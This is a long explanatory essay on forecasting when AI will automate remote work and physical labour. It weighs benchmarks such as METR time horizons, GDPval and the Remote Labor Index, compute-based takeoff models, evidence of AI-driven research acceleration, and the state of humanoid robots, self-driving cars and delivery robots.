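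The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AIs. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart need not mean steady progress, and nobody knows how much harder tasks become for AIs as their length increases from a week to a year.

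### Tests that resemble paid work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only show when AI could do the kind of work that METR tests. Other researchers have used tasks from a wider range of jobs.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 soon reached parity with the experts but, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out, the economic effects of AI stayed small.

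AI agents did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025. Its 240 projects were paid jobs that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural drawings and small video games. Judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, though GPT-5 had matched or beaten the experts on about 39% of GDPval tasks. These scores are too old to describe current models, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of task matters. A GDPval task comes with instructions and reference files and usually requires only one document. A freelance project can require many files in specialised formats, and a client may reject all the work because one part is broken.

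*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Thompson and colleagues at MIT, uses a broader sample of more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupational tasks. Workers in those occupations provided over 17,000 evaluations of AI output. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, AI would reach a success rate of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029, at a minimally sufficient standard.

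They also found that success fell gradually as tasks got longer, whereas METR's curve is steep. A steep curve means that AI masters tasks suddenly once its horizon passes their length, while a gradual one means that it improves at short and long tasks together but still fails occasionally at both for years. Workers would then have more warning, and full automation would take longer than the first impressive results suggest. However, the study covers only text, so it is a poor guide to jobs that depend on drawings, video or moving between programs.

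In February 2026, an Epoch AI employee tested AI agents on three tasks from the staff's own work. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the employee would still have preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article from one website to another and made up the footnotes. The employee estimated a 5% to 10% chance that AI would be able to do each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, depending on the task.

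None of the three results in Epoch AI's trial was good enough for the employee to use in practice, which was the standard set. After feedback on the article, the AI added the missing graphs and links, though new problems appeared. But the trial was small and informal. The employee chose tasks that were likely to be hard for AI and spent no more than an hour on each, so a more practised user might have got further. Companies have also released stronger models since.

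### How AI can pass the tests and fail at the job

Part of the explanation is that errors compound over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and an error in any of them spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job correctly 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

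Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR's human testers had little background knowledge of the projects, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire could do in eight hours. Somebody who knew the project might need far less time. The tasks also have clear instructions, and a program can check most of the answers. METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes that had passed automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

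Models learn checkable tasks faster for a related reason. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

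The size of the gap is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizon with the length of task that AI can do in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half if the real-work horizon grew as fast as the benchmark horizon, or three years if it doubled every seven months. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so three years is the safer estimate.

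A forecaster could measure how much faster people work with AI instead of using benchmarks, but that has proved difficult too. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that the same group saved 18% of their time, with a range from 38% saved to 9% lost. The true saving may be larger, because some developers who benefited most from AI were unwilling to take part or left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. Developers' own estimates can't replace these measurements, because METR had found them quite unreliable.

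Finally, the content of a job changes as AI takes over parts of it. Once AI can write good questions for a podcast, for example, the interviewer mainly contributes follow-up questions during the conversation. The Epoch employee expected to keep doing such work for several years after AI had mastered all three February tasks. Forecasters who judge a job by its most visible task will therefore tend to choose dates that are too early.

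### From computing power to automated tasks

Forecasters can avoid choosing a benchmark by starting with the resources that produce better AI. Tom Davidson did this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and later models use much of the same structure.

The central quantity is *effective compute*, *C* × *S*, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI and *S* is the efficiency of the software compared with a base year. Better algorithms make software more efficient by achieving the same result with fewer operations. A company that uses ten times as many operations and makes its software ten times as efficient raises its effective compute a hundredfold.

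Davidson then assumed that the share of mental tasks AI could do depended on effective compute. His central guess was that automating all of them would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the early 2020s, and that automating 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times less. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would go from 20% to 100% in four years. Davidson's median was about three years, because effective compute grows faster as automation proceeds. Early automation attracts investment, which buys more chips, and lets AI contribute to hardware and software research.

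The result depends most on the 10^36 figure, which came partly from comparisons with the human brain and could be wrong by many powers of ten. At tenfold growth a year, a 1,000-fold error moves the final date by three years. The 10,000-fold gap and the assumptions about how quickly research gets harder matter more for the speed of the transition. Three years later, the model is interesting mainly for its structure. Its weakest point is still that nobody has observed how the share of all tasks automated changes with training compute when that share is anywhere near 100%.

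GATE, which Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, includes a similar relation in a model of the whole economy. The model has more than forty parameters. In each period, the economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary machinery, chips, and research into hardware and software. The largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do. Chips not used for training run AI workers on those tasks, so AI may be able to do a task before there are enough chips to do much of it. More automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

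The strongest feedback in GATE therefore runs through money and factories, and doesn't require any company to automate its own researchers. The basic version also sets investment at the level a well-informed planner would choose. Because automating the economy would be worth so much, this planner would spend far more on AI than companies do now. Real investors don't know whether the relation between compute and automation holds, so the model is more useful for estimating how much investment would be justified than for predicting dates. Automation in GATE can also be much slower if chip factories are hard to build quickly or the last human tasks are hard to replace.

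### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a model in December 2025 that focuses on AI research. It begins with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then repeats a cycle. AI and human coders run experiments, which also require computing power. *Research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments, determines how much the researchers learn from them. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute, and the next AIs are better at both coding and research taste.

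In the first version, the forecasters used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need. They had to guess which horizon corresponded to the Automated Coder and whether the horizon would double faster over time. People disagreed widely about both. In mid-2026 the project added two alternatives, one based on the revenue of AI companies and the other on *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. The forecasters prefer coding uplift.

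In its simple form, this method needs three numbers. Uplift minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference, grows exponentially. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift at the milestone and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, chose an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. These inputs give a wait of 5 × log₂(19) months, or about 21 months from mid-2026. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

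| Uplift today | Uplift at the milestone | Doubling time, months | Wait, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
| 1.2, the top of a range from METR's trials | 20 | 5 | 33 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5, from the same company's surveys | 15 |
| 2 | 32, the median in the full model | 5 | 25 |

Disagreement about today's uplift changes the estimated date by more than a year and a half, even though that uplift is already happening. Raising the threshold adds only four months, because exponential growth covers the extra distance quickly. The whole table depends on growth remaining exponential. Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue versions gave nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs to all three.

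An Automated Coder is still far from an AI that can do all remote work. To predict when that more general AI will arrive, the forecasters have to estimate how fast research taste improves and how strongly better software speeds up further research. A 2026 revision also accounted for the time it takes to train a new model that uses a new algorithm, which lowered the chance of a very fast transition. Some assumptions bias the forecast towards later dates, such as leaving out AI's help in designing and making chips. The model also treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. If useful data about law, sales or management come only from years of deployment, as Tom Reed argues, the dates for those jobs are too early even if the dates for coding are right.

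The forecasts assume that the world moves as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. Simplifying the model can also change the dates. Thomas Kwa of METR cut it down to eight parameters in February 2026, and his version gave 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, years later than the dates the AI Futures forecasters favoured by that summer.

### Whether automated research can speed itself up

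In all these models, progress is much faster if AI can improve AI without waiting for more chips. In this *software feedback loop*, better software allows more or better AI researchers to run on the same chips, and they then improve the software further. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Economists summarise this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and AI labour is the only input research needs. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the amount of research done per month. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the doublings keep getting faster until the loop runs into some physical limit.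 If *r* is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first three take 6, 12 and 24 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Acceleration is harder if research also needs computing power for experiments. If that computing power matters as much as labour and does not increase, doubling the labour increases the amount of research by only about 41% (a factor of the square root of two). The loop then accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2.

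Until late 2026 there was little public evidence on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to the company's internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

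That is faster than well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But the index measures well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the change to AI.

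Cotra estimates how much AI must multiply research labour to double the pace of progress. Effective compute grows through more chips and better software. If each normally contributes half the growth and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Since experiments also limit software progress, Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes software improves two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Maintaining that pace takes even more labour as the easier ideas run out, so her final guess is around ten times as much.

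Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits the calculation. This is weak confirmation, because METR has found programmers' estimates of their own speedup unreliable. The calculation also assumes how much labour can make up for limited computing power, which is what most needs testing. If experiments matter more than Cotra supposes, the labour needed to explain the acceleration would be implausibly large, and some of the acceleration probably has another cause.

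*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: from better AI to more research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort to better AI. METR's report made Davidson much more confident in the first step, because a moderate improvement in AI had produced a large increase in labour. He changed his mind only a little about the second. A twofold speedup rules out the view that computing power was already a hard limit, but it could still become one later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. He now expects fully automated AI research considerably sooner, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Forecasters should also treat these two questions separately, because automating research sooner brings forward every later date, whereas a runaway loop would shorten the time between those dates.

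### The case for waiting decades

In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He objected that people who expect it sooner extrapolate from a general impression of how clever AI is, when nobody knows how clever it must be to do every job. He preferred to extrapolate from AI revenue, because customers pay for what AI is useful for.

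Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI, so Erdil used its revenue as his measure. He assumed that full automation would correspond to revenue of $20 trillion a year, which is what remote workers earn. Reaching that from about $160 billion a year in early 2025 takes seven doublings, or seven years if revenue doubles every year. But Erdil expected the growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, all seven take about 26 years. Nearly all the difference between a short and a long forecast therefore comes from the slowdown. His main precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice in the 25 years since, after adjusting for inflation.

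He also doubted the software feedback loop. Research involves much more than writing code, so he saw no reason for AI to automate research long before other remote work. He also thought extra researchers would soon run short of useful experiments without more chips and real-world data. He expected rapid acceleration only after AI had automated much of the economy, when higher output would pay for more of everything.

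His other argument draws on *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that arithmetic is easy for computers while the skills of a small child are hard. Evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but has had almost no time to improve our ability to do long division. People judge difficulty by their own effort, so they underestimate what AI has left to learn. For example, the agents did very badly at copying an article from one website to another, the most boring of the three Epoch tasks.

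Erdil adds that AI's advantage in speed and cost should shrink as it moves to tasks for which evolution prepared us better. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at work such as online research. He concludes that the first AIs able to do all remote work may need as much computing power as the brains they replace. If a brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of four million brains. Under his assumptions about prices and spending, the total computing power of such chips would exceed that of all human brains within 20 years.

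That comparison overstates the computing power needed to automate remote work, since most people don't work at a computer. If 500 million full-time workers did all remote work, matching the computing power of their brains would take 125 times as many chips as there were in 2024, or seven doublings, compared with eleven for all of humanity. AIs also don't sleep, and companies can use them first to replace the best-paid workers. Erdil acknowledged such advantages but pointed out that they had not yet made AI unusually productive. The AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, close to the average output of a person.

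Moravec's paradox is also consistent with a faster forecast than Erdil's. Epoch AI reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight, clicking through programs as a person does, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but also double about twice a year. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at that rate this skill would be about three years behind programming. The paradox explains why AI masters some tasks later than others, but a forecast of decades also requires evidence that progress on those tasks is slower, or that it has hardly begun on some important ones.

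### What 2026 has changed

Erdil's forecast required the AI industry's growth to be slowing by early 2026, but revenue growth has so far sped up. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. This is a different series from Nvidia's revenue, and much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total.

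METR's report is also evidence against his view that algorithmic progress would not speed up substantially before AI had automated much of the economy, since its pace has apparently doubled at Anthropic. He also gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. That prediction is unresolved, because a doubling at one company is far smaller than the speed-up he described.

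The field tests fit his view better. In February the Epoch employee could use none of the three results, and in November METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI had designed. Designing evaluations is research, which the software feedback loop would have to automate. People who expect a short wait can answer that the loop has sped up without good judgement from AI, because humans supply the judgement while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. This can make research several times faster, but humans still choose the experiments. To replace them, AI would have to learn to recognise a good research idea months before anyone can check whether it worked, and automatic scoring gives it little practice at that.

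## Estimating when robots can do the physical work

An AI that could do every job done at a computer would still need machines to dig, build, carry and repair. When those machines will be ready depends on their *control* (the AI that runs them), their *hardware* (such as hands, sensors, legs and batteries), how long they work before breaking down, and how many of them exist. Even a very capable AI may be unable to mend a pump if its robot's hands are too clumsy, and robots that can mend pumps will change little while there are only a few hundred of them.

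### What robots do in late 2026

Most robots at work today are specialised. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of them fixed, single-purpose machines. China also produced 12,800 *humanoids* (robots shaped roughly like a person), about 90% of the world total.

Humanoid production is growing fast from that small base. The analysts at Counterpoint Research (2026) count more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of them. Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

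Other counts of humanoid shipments in the first half differ. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites an estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. American companies are far behind. Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

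Few humanoids do industrial work. Counterpoint finds that of those shipped in the first half, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Over 60% went into entertainment, research and producing training data, and another 19% guide or serve customers. AgiBot's G2 works on production lines for electronics and car parts, and Galbot has tested its robots on the battery maker CATL's production lines. MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still half as efficient as people.

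Price is less of an obstacle. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts Unitree's child-sized G1 at around $13,500 and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

### The case that control is the bottleneck

In the interview, Cotra and Lee agree that humanoids are not very useful yet but disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies", and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars.

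Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supports this view with examples of machines under human control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. Machines controlled by people could do much more. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers moved by a cable and no sense of touch. Binder argues that hardware is not what holds robots back, because people can do so much with such simple hardware.

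He adds that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since those jobs already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. This nearly follows from the definition of remote work, because a person can steer a robot from a distance through a computer. An AI that could do all remote work could therefore do anything a human operator could do with the same robot. But the benchmarks that forecasters use to predict when AI will be able to do remote work don't test robot steering, so this skill may arrive later than those forecasts suggest.

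Remote operation can also help tell the two problems apart. Suppose a skilled operator spends a day doing a job through a robot. If the operator can do a task that the AI can't, the problem is control, but if the operator can't do it either, the problem is the hardware or the connection between operator and robot.

Binder's examples pass this test only for selected tasks. As he says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so it didn't have to be as fast or cheap as ordinary work. Prosthesis users can feel the pull of the cable in their shoulder, and most also have a natural hand. The examples are good evidence that simple hardware is enough for many jobs, but weaker evidence that it is enough for every job at a competitive cost, which full automation requires.

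### The case that hands and touch are the bottleneck

The best-known argument on the other side is roboticist Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks's companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

According to Brooks, Tesla and Figure train humanoids by filming people doing manual tasks and expect a learning system to work out the movements. They hope to repeat the success of AI systems that learned to handle speech, images and language from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. For example, speech recognition systems receive sound already divided into frequency bands, a method that grew out of telephone engineers' work on what a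 listener needs to understand a distant voice. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and play back touch, so videos leave out much of the information that people's hands rely on.

Brooks illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been anaesthetised. She fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can see the match and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks says nobody has built touch sensing as good as such tasks seem to need, or jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, where two parallel fingers remain the most common kind of hand.

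The match experiment does not prove that robots need touch for such tasks. The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, and she had no time to practise that way. A robot that learned the task without touch from the start might do better.

A common reply to Brooks is that robots don't need to feel as people do. Collier mentioned in the interview that self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that a robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared and other sensors. A reader made a similar point under Brooks's essay, and Brooks answered that he was arguing only against the plan to rely on ordinary cameras.

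Brooks's argument is strong against the training methods that Tesla and Figure were describing in 2025, but companies can add sensors if video proves insufficient. They would then have to collect data from those sensors, which existing videos can't supply. A group at MIT has begun doing this with a glove that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot hand along with their own, and its touch sensors record the contact.

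The tasks that robots can already do don't settle the matter. Binder points out that robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels requires only a pinching grip, little force at the wrist and precision of one to three centimetres. Holson has proposed fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. A robot that could do many such tasks without separate training for each would be much stronger evidence for Binder's view.

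Brooks also expected it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably deployed humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Unitree already makes a profit, but its G1 sells best in research and education, where buyers don't depend on skilful hands. The Walker S will be a better test, because its maker, UBTECH, sells mainly to car and electronics factories. UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for the robot from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Repeat orders from factories that have used the Walker S for a year would suggest that Brooks was too pessimistic.

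### Balance and safety

Walking robots can also injure people nearby. Human tendons store energy from one step and release it in the next, but humanoid robots are stiff and stay upright using powerful motors that add energy whenever they begin to tip. If a robot falls, that energy can swing a metal leg into somebody. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy rises by at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

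A developer of the humanoid Digit replied that factories can physically separate humanoids from workers, as they already do with other robots. A mine or chip factory with no people in it wouldn't need this separation. The risk of falls is therefore a greater obstacle to robots in homes and workplaces shared with people than to self-sufficient AI. Robots can also use wheels wherever the floor is flat.

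### Durability and repair

Lee agrees with Brooks about hands but considers energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs just as important. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself.

These weaknesses reduce one of the main advantages of machines, which is that they don't need sleep. A humanoid that produces half as much per hour as a person has to work 16 hours a day to match an eight-hour shift. If it has to charge for one hour after every two hours of work, it can work at most 16 hours a day, which leaves no time for repairs. Replaceable batteries would help, but the repairs might still require people. If 100 robots each broke down once a week and each repair took a technician four hours, the repairs would occupy ten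 technicians full-time.

Makers publish much more about shipments than about breakdowns. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The company told the newspaper that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". Its output is good evidence of progress in designing for mass production, but not in long-term maintenance.

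Rental prices could make it easier to judge how durable robots are. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that companies will set up platforms to manage and maintain leased robots. If the company renting out a robot has to pay for its repairs, frequent breakdowns will raise the rental price.

### Self-driving cars and delivery robots

Self-driving cars are the most useful precedent for the delay between a working prototype and wide use. Google started its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and they operate in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

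Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which would be a fivefold increase in 14 months, or a doubling every six months. If it succeeds, most of the delay will have come from getting the technology good enough to expand, and relatively little from the expansion itself. This fits Cotra's view that control was the bottleneck, because ordinary cars had existed for a century. But Waymo could equip vehicles from existing car factories, whereas humanoid makers have to build much of their industry from scratch.

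The number of vehicles does not show all the costs of the service. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) notes that a larger fleet also needs teleoperators, people who assist the cars remotely. Waymo completed a record 1.5 million rides in California in September, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

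Starship's delivery robots have spread more slowly, although they are much simpler. The company began its service in the English city of Milton Keynes in 2018 (Hunt, 2026, *Starship Technologies May Expand Milton Keynes Delivery Robot Service Nationwide*). Lee was impressed by its robots on a university campus, but Starship is now giving up the campus market, leaving more than 60 campuses and moving a fleet of 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*). Starship Technologies (2026) describes the change as a shift towards groceries and hot food. The robots work, but they are still not widely used eight years after the launch in Milton Keynes.

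Rare situations also remain a problem. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, argues that these should delay humanoids less than self-driving cars, because a slow, light robot does less damage when it makes a mistake. That is usually true, but The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes an exception in Tallinn in October 2026. The robot crossed on a red light, a bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were injured. Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals.

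Both precedents come from public streets, where companies need permits and can't control what other people do. A mine owner can clear the site and change the layout to suit the machines, so adoption there could be faster. But neither a taxi nor a delivery robot needs hands, so the precedents are little help in estimating how long it will take to develop a robot that can repair a pump.

### From thousands of robots to 100 million

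Once a prototype has all the abilities one would expect of a person, Lee thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. A simple calculation gives similar figures. If factories make *P* robots in the first year and multiply their output by *g* each year, the total after *n* years is

*P* × (*g*^*n* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles every year, building a total of 100 million robots takes between 13 and 14 years, and building a billion takes about 17. If production triples every year, it takes about nine years to build 100 million and about 11 to build a billion.

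Production has already passed that starting point. If shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026 only match those in the third, manufacturers will ship about 54,000 humanoids this year. Cumulative shipments from the start of 2026 would reach 100 million in late 2036 if annual shipments double each year, and in mid-2033 if they triple.

Counterpoint's figures imply that output is roughly tripling this year, while TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) forecasts 107% growth in Chinese shipments. Growth could also slow. In April, IDC (2026) forecast just over 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. Reaching that level from 54,000 requires growth of about 75% a year, and at that pace cumulative shipments would reach 100 million in late 2038.

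These calculations assume that robots never wear out. If each robot instead lasts *L* years, only those built in the last *L* years still work. When output doubles yearly, these are a fraction 1 − 2^(−*L*) of all the robots ever built, which is half if robots last one year and seven eighths if they last three. The table starts from 54,000 robots in 2026.

| Working life | 100 million working robots if output doubles yearly | If output triples yearly | New robots needed each year to maintain 100 million |
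|---|---|---|---|
| No wear | Late 2036 | Mid-2033 | None |
| 3 years | Early 2037 | Mid-2033 | 33 million |
| 1 year | Late 2037 | Late 2033 | 100 million |
| 3 months | Mid-2039 | Late 2034 | 400 million |
| 1 week | Early 2043 | Start of 2037 | 5.2 billion |

A short working life for robots only slightly delays the date when there are enough of them, because most robots in a fast-growing industry are new. If production doubles every year, robots that last only one year delay that date by one year. Replacing them is the larger problem, because maintaining 100 million robots that last a year would mean making 100 million a year, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world now makes. If production levelled off at 10 million a year and each robot lasted three years, there could never be more than 30 million in use.

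It is harder to decide whether the calculation should include all of today's humanoids. If it includes only the 18% that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of the year, and that share holds for the full year, the starting point falls to about 9,700. The date for reaching 100 million with yearly doubling then moves to 2039, even if no robots wear out. Cotra recognises that much of the disagreement with Lee is about whether existing humanoids count, and therefore whether the trend has begun.

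When robots can do the physical work depends partly on whether control or hardware is the bottleneck. If robots lack only good control, a software update could make millions of existing machines useful almost at once. If they lack good hands, manufacturers would have to refit or replace those machines, and the number of useful robots would start again from near zero.

The date also depends on how many robots are needed. Cotra suggests millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Starting from 54,000 robots, with yearly doubling and none wearing out, the total would reach five million in mid-2032. Whether output can keep doubling for that long depends on how fast robot factories can build more robot factories.

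### Specialised machines and the last 1%

Lee expects most of the machines that automate 95% to 99% of a job to be specialised, such as robots bolted to the factory floor and self-driving lorries, because they will be cheaper than humanoids. His forecast fits the figures so far. China made about 43 industrial robots for every humanoid in 2025, and Amazon was using more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses, most of them specialised, according to Sexton.

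People might keep doing the last 1% of a job partly because paying them for it costs so little. A full-time job of 2,000 hours a year costs $60,000 at $30 an hour. If a specialised machine takes over 99% of the work, the remaining 20 hours cost $600 a year. Even a $13,500 humanoid would be a poor purchase for that one job. It would make more sense if it could serve dozens of machines on the same site, but it would have to be versatile and reliable to do so.

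Cotra expects physical automation to follow the same course as mental automation. Programmers first wrote separate software for easy mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Later, AI systems trained on broad data learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Self-driving cars are an intermediate case, because they handle many situations but can only drive. Cotra thinks mining, construction and unexpected repairs will require robots with much more general abilities.

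Such robots don't have to look human. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms and redesigning production around machines. Brooks predicts that within fifteen years the word "humanoid" will also cover robots with wheels, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups in place of hands. Galbot, which Counterpoint ranks third among humanoid makers, has already launched a two-armed model on wheels.

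Lee's cost argument is stronger for full automation than for self-sufficient AI. A company has little reason to replace a worker who costs $600 a year, but an AI population that had to survive without people would need a machine for that job at almost any price.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities and especially their cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid rise in their number, even if they were unimpressive, would suggest he is wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines, with bigger knobs for example. Rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids would suggest to him that people will keep an essential role.

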